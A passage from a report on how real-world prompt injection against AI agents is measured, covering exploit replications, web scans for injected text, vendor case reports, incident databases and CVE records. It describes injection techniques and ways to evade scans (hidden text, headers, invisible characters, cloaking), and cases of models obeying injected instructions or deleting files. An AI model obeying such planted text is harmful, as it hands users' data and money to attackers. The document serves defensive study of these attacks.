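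Most of the harm from prompt injection came from cases that did not rebuild a public exploit. Twelve other cases rebuilt published exploits of shipped products, such as EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Eleven of the 12 did not reproduce in the main runs, and together the 12 caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. Many of those sessions did not test the model's resistance, because the injected text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions with a log. Counting only those 108, the harm rate was still no more than about 2%.

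The replications don't show that current models are safe from this kind of attack, because they used fixed attacks that were already public, and vendors may have trained newer models to resist them. Real attackers can write new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a public competition in which contestants succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, which the replications did not require.

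### Why many failures later worked

The 51 failed replications went through a repair loop, in which AI agents read the transcripts and judged whether the model or the rebuilt incident had prevented the harm. If it was the model, the same replication was run on older and weaker models, and 23 of the 51 then reproduced the harm with no change to the build. Wang and colleagues interpret these 23 cases as mistakes that current models no longer make.

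Another 16 failures reproduced in later rounds. Three needed only more turns for the agent to reach the end of a long task. Eleven failures depended on a product detail that the report had left out, and 8 of those reproduced once the builders added it. In four prompt injection exploits, the missing detail was that the product's interface automatically loads images in the agent's reply, which can send data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. A rebuilt agent without that feature could follow the injected text fully without leaking any data.

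Eight of the 12 public exploits ran again in this loop. GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, reproduced five of them, and four of those five passed the statistical test. The five main models each reproduced between zero and four. In five of the repaired replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in at least five of its ten incident sessions, while the controls caused none in 100 sessions.

Repeated repair gives each claim several chances to succeed, so it tends to raise the number of reproduced incidents. The builders also made every change to the control, which guards against changes that make the harm likely even without the hazard. However, they could still gradually arrive at a version more dangerous than the original product.

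### What a failed replication means

A replication can fail because the report is wrong, because the tested models no longer make the mistake, or because the rebuilt incident lacks something that the original had. The last is common. To check for it, Wang and colleagues ran an inexpensive model with instructions to obey everything in its inputs. If that model cannot reach the harm, a normal model's failure to reach it is little evidence of resistance. The check raised a warning for 44 of the 51 failed replications but only 6 of the 55 supported or suggestive ones.

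Twelve replications never worked. Seven involved destructive commands or cloud services, and their reports described the harmful command but little of the session that led to it. In three, agents under evaluation would have had to take a step that the task gave them no reason to take. The other two were EchoLeak and a data leak through a GitHub connector for AI agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the injected requests in both as attacks and refused them. Researchers had demonstrated both exploits on shipped products, so a different model's refusal in a simulation is no reason to doubt that they worked.

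When the team tried a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies to the incident version of 30 replications. An outside tester cannot tell from these blocked runs what the model would have done without the filter.

### What zero successes can rule out

Even a well-built replication with no harm leaves room for a substantial success rate. Wang and colleagues calculate how much room with the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion. It keeps every possible rate p that lies close enough to the observed rate, where "close enough" means within z standard errors and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The standard error for n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the observed rate is zero, the highest rate the method keeps satisfies

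p = z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = z²(1 − p)/n, and solving for p gives

p = z²/(n + z²)

If an injection never succeeds in 15 replication runs, the upper bound of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is z²/(n + z²), which is about 3.84/18.84, or 20%. For 30 runs without a success, the bound is 3.84/33.84, or about 11%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 380 runs without a success.

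The 15 runs normally come from five models, so the 20% bound applies to the average across those models. For a single model with three clean runs, the bound is 56%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 138 clean sessions give a bound of 2.7%, but that bound applies to the average over many different attacks, and one of them could work far more often.

An attacker can profit from rates well below these bounds. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes how an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. If the email worked on 1% of the agents that read it, the attacker could expect ten successes, or about 110 at a rate of 11%, and would lose very little from the failures.

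An attacker with one target can also keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At an 11% success rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this formula can overstate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Some targets probably fail early while others resist almost every attempt. Even so, a success rate that 15 or even 30 runs could easily miss rose to 63% within 100 attempts.

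Requiring reliable reproduction can exclude serious attacks. OpenAI (2026) accepts prompt injection reports in its safety bug bounty only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This rule makes reports easier to verify, but it also excludes an attack that works 15% of the time, which would compromise about 150 of every 1,000 agents it targeted.

### What the experiment cannot recover

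Outside replicators do not see the vendor's logs, and public reports seldom give the model version, system prompt, earlier conversation or tool output just before the harmful action. Replicators fill these gaps with neutral defaults and use current models, because the original model is often unknown and the vendor may have retired it. A successful replication therefore shows that the reported mistake can happen with the models tested, but the original agent may have been more or less likely to make it.

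An investigator inside the organisation can start from the event itself. Cai and colleagues tested a tool called Origin on eight attacks against five applications, using the logs and source code. In each case, an analyst could find the function call that had brought in the malicious content. The tool doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model determines the next step, so even with full access, this kind of tracing isn't yet available for some of the agents where it is most needed.

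Another limitation of the simulations is that all the replications used the same simple program to connect the model to its tools. Wang and colleagues ran ten of the destructive-action cases in two shipped products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, and found similar harm rates. They did not run the 12 public prompt injection exploits in either product, so nobody has checked whether those results would hold there. The team also found seven reproduced replications in which the control differed from the incident copy in more than the hazard. Five of these were among the 32 supported results, and part of their measured effect may come from the faulty control.

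A replication also cannot show what happened on a particular day. Even if a rebuilt copy of Cline's issue-answering agent followed the instructions in the title of issue 8904 every time, the token could still have leaked by another route.

A more direct test is possible if the original session was saved. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions from their own experiments, stopped each one just before the first harmful step, and had the same model choose its next step five times. They then repeated this with one change to the context. In 13 sessions, removing the attacker's text at least halved the harm, while adding a neutral note did not. In 14 others, the model seldom repeated the harm even when the context was unchanged. Maria's vendor could run this test on Monday's session, with and without the white paragraph, if it had kept the full context and still had the same version of the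 model.

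## Scans of the web for injected text

Case reports and replications start with someone who noticed an event and wrote about it. In a scan, researchers instead search a large collection of web pages for injected text and record what they find, whether or not anyone has complained. Drug regulators call this kind of planned search active surveillance. It suits prompt injection because software can find text that human readers can't see, such as white text on a white background. But finding injected text on a page establishes only that it was there, so each result counts as an attempt until someone finds other evidence that the injection worked.

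### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues ran the most detailed scan. They processed about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added 3,346 records from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which find machines that no web page links to.

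The researchers searched for fixed phrases because running a language model over every page would have cost too much. They collected typical wordings from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapped in common alternatives for the verbs and nouns. The final list had 3,963 phrases. The Aho–Corasick algorithm looks for all of them in a single pass through each page.

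The search produced 31,206 candidate matches, and 15,387 of them turned out to be injected text. Most of the rest were harmless because an article that explains prompt injection contains the same words as an attack. The reviewers asked whether the text worked as an instruction to an automated system or only described or quoted one. To apply that test to so many matches, they went through several steps:

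1. They grouped matches with the same phrase, surrounding text and place in the page, so that one decision could cover a whole family.
2. They accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends before the page itself.
3. They read a random sample of 1,000 groups to learn what the harmless cases looked like, such as tutorials and code examples, and gave similar matches the same label.
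4. They opened representative pages from the remaining sites, starting with those that hid the text.
5. They read whatever was left one match at a time.

Two reviewers worked on separate parts of the collection and cross-checked 200 random entries from each. They settled disagreements by discussion but don't report how often they disagreed, so it's hard to judge how consistent the labels are.

The rule about headers matters because 7,887 of the confirmed texts, about half, were in headers. The rule is reasonable, since no web standard calls for a header that tells a machine to ignore its instructions, so somebody must have put it there on purpose. But many AI systems receive only the text of a page and not its headers, so a typical assistant may never receive about half of the confirmed attempts.

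In the Common Crawl part, 12,075 of 27,860 candidates were confirmed, so most entries in a registry that accepted raw phrase matches would be false positives. The confirmed texts were on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000, and on 285 hosts, about one in 87,000. Site operators had written 81% of the texts, so only a small part of the collection fits the familiar picture of a stranger planting text on somebody else's website. Another 18% were in material that third parties had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments and posts.

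### What the injected text asks for

Khodayari and colleagues grouped texts that differed by only a few words into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of all cases. The most common template appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts, while another appeared 550 times on a single host. The 15,387 texts therefore represent far fewer separate decisions to attack.

They also labelled each text by its apparent objective. One text can have several labels, so the label counts add up to more than the number of texts.

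| Objective | Texts | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors, for instance by making them include a telltale phrase | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
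| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive and protecting material as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. The collection covers 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 have both labels. On most of these sites, the nonsense instruction is probably the owner's protest against companies that copy web pages to train AI models. It is still attempted prompt injection, but counting it together with attempted theft would badly misrepresent the danger. Only 13 texts were attempts to obtain secrets, and 157 contained destructive commands.

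The labels also depend on the search. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the texts are direct attempts to replace the model's task. That's partly because many of their search phrases were instructions to abandon the current task, so the search was less likely to find subtler texts.

To see how long injected text lasts, the researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained injected text at that point, compared with 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier. These figures overstate how long the text lasts, because they leave out pages whose owners had removed it before October 2025. Of 4,608 texts in ordinary page elements, 1,583 were missing when the researchers opened the pages in January 2026, although some sites may have shown their automated browser a different version.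 Anyone who reports injected text should therefore save a copy of the page the same day.

### Whether models followed it

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 different injected texts, chosen at random from those they had found. For each text, they took one page that contained it, gave the page to 13 language models in four formats, and asked for a summary. They checked all 5,200 answers by hand and found that the models had followed the injected text in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

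The format made a large difference. The last column below leaves out runs in which the model failed to produce a usable answer.

| Format given to the model | Complied | Run failed | Complied, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text with all markup removed | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% |
| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
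| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% |

The likely reason is that markup shows which text is hidden. Once software strips the markup, a concealed paragraph looks like any other. The three smallest models were the most susceptible, and complied in 8% of their plain-text runs. Khodayari and colleagues warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses partly reflect pages that were too long for some models. The last column suggests that page length explains only a little of the difference, assuming the failed runs would otherwise have had similar results to the completed ones.

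It is harder to correct for the absence of headers from three of the four formats. Injected text in a header could reach the model only in the raw response. If the sample contained many such texts, the rates for the other three formats are too low as a measure of resistance, for the same reason that some of Wang and colleagues' replications tested very little.

The models also had no tools and could only write a summary, so an answer full of random numbers counted as compliance even though nobody would lose files or money. In six runs the model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway. The 1.6% is a fair estimate of how often models summarising a page follow the crude injected text now on the public web, but it is weak evidence of how often an attack written for a particular agent and tested beforehand would succeed.

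### Google's 32% rise

Google published its own scan in April 2026, also using Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages. It filtered the pages in three stages. Software first looked for common phrases. Google's language model Gemini then judged the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in the surrounding document. Finally, people reviewed the results. The model was useful because most of the raw matches were in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues needed manual checks for the same reason.

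The remaining texts were mostly unsophisticated. Some were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others were meant to add helpful information to a summary, promote a business, or keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete the user's files, but most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

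The most widely repeated result is that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could have been from 2,500 detections to 3,300 or from 25 to 33, and the smaller increase could easily be chance.

A rough calculation shows how many detections Google would have needed. If detections are independent, a count of n varies by chance with a standard error of about √n. The increase from n to 1.32n is 0.32n, and its standard error is √(n + 1.32n), or √(2.32n). For the increase to exceed 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold, n must be at least

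n = 1.96² × 2.32 / 0.32² ≈ 87

For a 32% rise to stand out from chance, the November scan would need about 87 independent malicious detections. Copies of one template on one website are not independent, so it makes sense to count sites. Khodayari and colleagues found destructive commands on 24 hosts and attempts to obtain secrets on 10, in about half a snapshot plus their two other sources. A full snapshot might therefore contain around 70 such sites, which is slightly too few. The two teams may have defined the category differently, so this is only a rough estimate.

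A larger archive could also explain the increase. If the November snapshot had 2.2 billion pages and the February one 2.9 billion, detections would rise by 32% even if injected text had become no more common. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for this. Its conclusion that interest in these attacks is growing may well be correct, but this percentage is weak evidence for it. Publishing the number of malicious pages, the number of sites and the number of pages scanned for each month would resolve most of the uncertainty.

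Google searched an archive of pages and did not observe any agent reading them, but some news coverage presented the scan as evidence of successful attacks. AI News (2026) reported that web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", and Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that attackers were now executing indirect prompt injection against production systems. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was more careful, and noted that Google had found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

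### Cases from security vendors

Security companies also look for injected text, both in the data their products collect and through separate searches. The most substantial account is *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks. *Fooling AI Agents* describes twelve cases, plus one that Unit 42 considers the first real attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. In that case, a web page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 separate hidden attempts to make the reviewing system approve the advertisement, many of them labelled by method in the code.

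The advertisement is good evidence that somebody worked hard on an attack for money, but it doesn't show that the attack worked. Unit 42 writes that it is "not aware of any confirmed real-world instances" of success against ad-checking agents.

Unit 42 also rates the severity of each case as low, medium, high or critical. Because defenders can rarely see which methods succeed, it bases the rating on what the attacker wants. Nonsense output is low, a biased hiring decision medium, fraud high, and the destruction or theft of data critical. Oddly, this makes a single hidden instruction to an AI system to delete its database critical, along with a request for a company's contact details in the footer of a personal website, while the advertisement with 24 attempts is only high. This rating describes the worst outcome if the attack fully succeeds. A registry could record it as the attacker's aim,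 but should keep it separate from any rating of the harm.

Unit 42's article gives percentages without totals. Nonsense output made up 28.6% of the attackers' aims, data destruction 14.2% and getting past content review 9.5%. To within a tenth of a percentage point, these shares fit 6, 3 and 2 cases out of 21, but also 600, 300 and 200 out of 2,100. Unit 42 also doesn't explain how pages entered its data, which makes comparisons difficult. It classed 37.8% of delivery methods as visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 of their 15,387 texts, or 1.5%, visible on the displayed page. The two groups clearly examined different collections, and neither share can be treated as a property of the whole web.

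Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten pages that the security company Forcepoint found in April 2026 using a few trigger phrases. The post includes no case of an AI system complying. The intent behind some of the texts is also unclear. Sewani classes one as an attempt to steal a secret key, but it tells the AI system not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Its author may have wanted to stop people from solving the puzzle with AI. Sewani also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a well-known phrase from one another would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues saw no evidence of coordination in their much larger collection.

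Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* also tested what it had found. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and told agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid. A second site impersonated a cryptocurrency service, and two models accepted it as legitimate in some conditions. None did so when they also had the real site for comparison. These results are demonstrations, since the agent was Zscaler's own and no real money moved, though Zscaler calls them "measurable real-world impact".

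Zscaler also looked for signs of an actual payment, which few scans can do. The site named a cryptocurrency address, and payments to such addresses are publicly visible. The address had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam asked for, so the payments probably came from something else. When injected text contains a public payment address, an outsider can at least check for harm without the victim's logs.

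These vendors' findings overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both list a site that tells agents to send $5,000, and Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a fake running-shoe site. Zscaler linked that site to nine others through one GitHub account, so a count of sites would include the same operation ten times. One of Sewani's ten findings closely resembles a template telling the assistant to send users to a particular address, which Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on a single host.

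All three companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, and their articles include sections on their own products. This affects which cases they choose and how they describe them. For example, a Forcepoint marketing page calls Sewani's ten examples "working attacks", which nothing in the original post supports. The companies' commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the pages they report existed, since they list the addresses and others can check them.

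### Where a web scan cannot look

Maria's email would not appear in any of these scans. Researchers who work from web archives cannot read private mailboxes, shared documents or company chat, where an agent is most likely to have access to something valuable. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login and sites that forbid automated copying, so it contains little social media. Google has seen injected text on social media and has planned a separate study.

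A phrase search of archived pages finds only familiar phrases. Khodayari and colleagues say they may have missed injections that were disguised, entirely new in wording, not in English, or inside images. An attacker can also avoid such a search by using methods found in some of the 24 attempts in the fake advertisement in Unit 42's article, such as invisible characters, non-Latin letters that look like Latin ones, or text that a script assembles only after the page has loaded. That page also contained simpler versions, but a more careful attacker could leave them out. A site can also show the injected text only to visitors that appear to be AI agents and serve a clean page to everyone else.

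Scans therefore probably miss skilled attacks more often than clumsy ones. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security firm Proofpoint has seen criminals advertise subscriptions to such tools on closed forums. So finding mostly unskilled attacks on the public web is not good evidence that attackers are unskilled.

Scans also don't show how many AI systems read a page. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text less often on the 10,000 most popular sites, and much more often on sites ranked between 100,000 and one million. Agents may rarely visit most of those lower-ranked sites. But an agent looking for an obscure software library could go straight to a page like the one Zscaler found, which its author had filled with search terms to attract such agents.

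### What AI providers could count

The company that runs an AI product may have logs that show whether an agent read the injected text and what it did next. A count of these events would cover email and private documents, and would show which attempts reached a real user. Some of the systems needed for such a count already exist. OpenAI says that automated systems continuously scan for prompt injection attempts and block them in real time, and a provider could count each blocked attempt.

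Providers mostly publish information about tests. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says Google finds new attacks on the AI features in products such as Gmail and Docs through its own human testers, automated testing, outside researchers who earn rewards, and public disclosures. Google then generates variations of these attacks and measures its defences by simulating attacks with and without each defence. Gavish doesn't give a count of attempts in users' real mail or documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of about 3% to 4% for indirect attacks on three versions of that model, but notes that these rates come from OpenAI's own test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

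Microsoft (2026) comes closest to provider telemetry, combining patterns on the public web with signals from its Defender security products. It found companies using buttons that offer to summarise a page but link to an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt also tells the assistant to remember the company as a source to recommend in future. Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft* reports more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Like the promotional texts in the web scans, these prompts come from ordinary businesses seeking an advantage. The totals don't show how many people clicked the links or how many assistants saved the instruction.

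Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a case in which the target itself found the attempts. In March 2026, the company discovered scripts on its hosting platform that contained text meant to mislead the AI system it uses to detect abuse. An operator in this position can check its own logs, which provide much more evidence than a web page alone.

Sophos reviewed a year of cases, up to June 2026, from the service that monitors its customers' networks. Staff had tagged 86 cases as involving AI, but the review confirmed only 34. In nearly all of those, criminals had disguised ordinary malware as a well-known AI product. This suggests that prompt injection rarely caused the break-ins that Sophos handled. It is weaker evidence about prompt injection in general, because an assistant that forwards a file using its normal permissions may not trigger alarms designed for malware.

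Even a complete count of the attempts that providers blocked would leave out the attacks that got through. OpenAI notes that systems which try to sort malicious inputs from normal ones usually fail to catch fully developed attacks. In one example it gives from 2025, a deceptive email reported by outside researchers worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests. To find such attacks, providers would also need to search their logs for harmful actions that the user had not requested.

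## Public incident databases and vulnerability records

Outsiders cannot search a provider's logs, so they rely on public collections of reported cases. Some collections list events that harmed people, and others list software weaknesses. The rules these collections apply to demonstrations matter especially for prompt injection, because most published cases are attacks that researchers carried out.

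### Incidents and issues

The AI Incident Database distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a published source, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's post-mortem, and anyone can submit one. An incident is an entry that an editor writes about a single event, with all the reports of that event attached. A second article about the same event would therefore add a report but not an incident.

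*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether a submission describes a specific event, whether an AI system was involved, whether that system helped cause the event, whether there was harm or credible near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge the cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The database records public allegations, which its editors don't independently verify.

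A submission that describes a danger but no qualifying event becomes an *issue*. Most material on prompt injection falls into this category. Atherton and McGregor normally keep a proof-of-concept attack out of the incident collection unless it led to harm or credible near harm outside the test. They also treat a study as an issue if it reports a pattern without identifying particular events. The 15,387 injected texts that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web would therefore probably count as one issue.

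An incident counts as near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevented the harm. A built-in safeguard that worked as designed usually doesn't count. If the firm's mail gateway had held back Maria's payroll file, an editor could record near harm, since the gateway is not part of the assistant. If the assistant had recognised the white paragraph and ignored it, the case would usually not qualify. The incident collection therefore leaves out most of the near misses that vendors' own defences stop.

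Each entry in the AI Incident Database has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved, but none for the method of attack. The database guide's list of preferred terms doesn't include prompt injection either, so a user has to search the descriptions. In the Cline entry, for example, prompt injection appears only in the description. The entry is dated 17 February, when the unauthorised package appeared, although somebody had sent injected text to the agent on 28 January.

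The AI Incident Database also hosts optional labels from outside groups, some of which would be very useful for reporting prompt injection. One set, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington, includes a label that records whether the event was a test or demonstration in controlled conditions. An older label separates harm from near misses. Of 100 incidents with that label, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

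But most entries lack these labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET's harm labels when the database held more than 650. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of the hosted labelling schemes to the whole database.

### Collections built from news and public submissions

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses only news reports, although the organisation is developing a way for people to submit cases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups stories about the same event. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify the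 individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles. About 1,000 AI-related events enter this process each day. The methodology gives two figures for how many entries result, about 10 a day and about 30.

The OECD's monitor would class a demonstration or an attempt at prompt injection as a hazard if a newspaper covered it. Its two categories, incident and hazard, don't show whether any AI system followed the injected instructions. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles, so the label can depend on how journalists describe the event. Some coverage of Google's web scan described successful attacks that Google had not observed. If most articles about an event made similar claims, the monitor could record an incident when there had been only attempts. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, so a week-long investigation might never correct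 an entry based on the first headlines.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared it with the AI Incident Database and submitted an incident to each. Both databases accept submissions from anyone and review them before publishing. In May 2024, AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657. AIAAIC's definition of an incident covers public events that potentially cause harm, so a well-publicised demonstration could qualify.

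An AIAAIC editor could mention prompt injection in the fields for the technology or the issue. AIAAIC also has fields for harm, but Agarwal and Nene list none for compliance. Only six fields match between AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which makes the two collections hard to combine. AIAAIC had also submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's entries, so adding the two totals would count some events twice.

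### MITRE's two collections

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs two collections that deal more directly with attacks. One of them, ATLAS, is a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. Its entry for prompt injection separates the direct and indirect forms, as do the other standard schemes compared in *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026). ATLAS also marks each case study as an incident or an exercise, which separates most demonstrations from attacks on real victims. The technique label describes only the method, so readers have to check the case study for evidence that the system followed the injected instructions or that harm resulted.

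The second collection, AI Incident Sharing, is for events that organisations might not want to publish. According to MITRE, anyone can submit a report, and a group of trusted contributors receives an anonymised version. The form builds on STIX, a standard format for exchanging information about cyberattacks. MITRE (2024) wanted reports to cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The detection method is valuable for prompt injection because a case a customer noticed by chance suggests that the monitoring failed.

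Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to admit that an attack worked, but it also prevents outsiders from counting or checking the cases. MITRE (2025) planned to share anonymised information faster and produce vulnerability reports that others could reproduce.

### EchoLeak and the CVE system

Software security has a much older system for recording weaknesses, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which MITRE also operates. It gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number so that vendors, researchers and scanning software can refer to it the same way. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and large vendors can do so for their own products. Each record identifies the affected product, briefly describes the flaw and links to further information. It may also include a severity score and the type of weakness.

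EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is recorded as CVE-2025-32711. Copilot can read a user's email and files, and an unauthorised attacker could extract data from it over a network without the user clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft's description in the record uses the term "AI command injection", so a search of the descriptions for "prompt injection" would miss it.

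A CVE record identifies the product that had the flaw, and its severity score rates how much damage an attack could do. Neither is evidence that anyone suffered that damage, because a flaw can receive a CVE number before any attacker has used it. EchoLeak would have one CVE record whether attackers had used it to steal data a thousand times or someone had only demonstrated it once on a test account.

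Descriptions of EchoLeak can easily be misread as evidence that it had victims. Damianakis and Psounis include it among "vendor-confirmed, working exploits", which means that the attack worked on the product. Wang and colleagues cite a paper whose title calls EchoLeak "the first real-world" exploit of its kind. "Real-world" there refers to the product, so a cataloguer who took it to mean that there were victims would record a demonstration as an incident.

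Evidence of exploitation has to come from elsewhere. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a separate catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A flaw's absence from that catalogue is weak evidence that nobody exploited it, especially when an attack can leave the user with a normal-looking answer.

The following table compares where each collection puts a demonstration and a harmful incident.

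| Collection | Who supplies entries | Researcher's demonstration | Harm to a real victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, with review by editors | Usually an issue | Incident |
| OECD monitor | News outlets, with sorting by language models | Hazard | Incident |
| AIAAIC | Anyone, with review before publication | Can qualify as an incident | Incident |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE and outside contributors | Case study marked as an exercise | Case study marked as an incident |
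| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Outside its focus on real-world incidents | Anonymised record for trusted contributors |
| CVE | Vendors and other authorised organisations | Record of the weakness | The same record, with no entry for the victim |

### Bounties without advisories

A flaw enters the CVE system only if somebody requests or assigns a number, and vendors don't always do so. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Aonan Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University used prompt injection to hijack three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot. The attacks could steal API keys and access tokens. All three vendors paid a bounty, but none assigned a CVE number or published an advisory.

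The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that GitHub first dismissed the finding as a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, and later paid $500. It also reports that Anthropic updated a security section in its documentation. The article describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but Guan's write-up, which ThreatCluster reposted, puts it at $1,337.

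The researcher's account confirms the Google flaw and the payment for it. The claim that no CVE numbers or advisories were issued comes from the two news reports, which both draw on Guan and describe the situation in April 2026. A vendor could have published either since then.

Guan objects that some users have pinned their installation to an older, vulnerable version and may never learn about the problem. Scanning software looks for CVE numbers, so it won't warn them without one. If a newer version blocks a known way of stealing keys, these users have a practical reason to upgrade. A vendor might answer that prompt injection is a general weakness of language models and that no version is free of it. That is a reasonable argument against treating every successful injection as a separate flaw, but it doesn't apply well when an upgrade blocks a known attack.

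Vendors have also assigned CVE numbers to comparable flaws. Damianakis and Psounis list CVE-2025-53773, which let an attacker run code through GitHub Copilot. The number of CVE records for a product depends partly on its vendor's disclosure policy, so a vendor that publishes every flaw can look less secure than one that pays researchers and publishes nothing.

### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues assembled a catalogue of incidents before they rebuilt any. In six rounds of web searches, AI agents found 253 events first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's post-mortem or a researcher's disclosure. It confirmed 168 records as written and corrected 76. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

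Of the 244 verified events, 199 met the conditions for replication. An action that the agent chose had to have caused the harm, and it had to be possible to reproduce the event without training a model. Wang and colleagues excluded events in which the vendor's own infrastructure failed or the agent's owner was malicious. The remaining cases divide as follows:

| Type of evidence | Cases | Prompt injection | Share |
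|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on a shipped product | 89 | 76 | 85% |
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| Vendor evaluation or threat report | 38 | 4 | 11% |
| All eligible cases | 199 | 82 | 41% |

In the 76 demonstrations of prompt injection, the researchers obtained data in 44 cases and changed a system without authorisation in 27. By contrast, 62 of the 72 cases of harm in the wild involved no attacker. The most common harm in those 72 cases was data loss, for instance when an agent deleted files in the wrong place.

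### How reliable the labels are

Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each read a summary of every report and labelled it on six dimensions, including whether there was an attacker and what the root cause was. Their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for whether the agent's decision had caused the harm to 0.88 for the type of attacker. They disagreed on at least one label in 134 incidents, and GPT-5.6-luna broke the tie. When all three models chose different values, another model pass proposed an answer and one of the researchers made the final decision.

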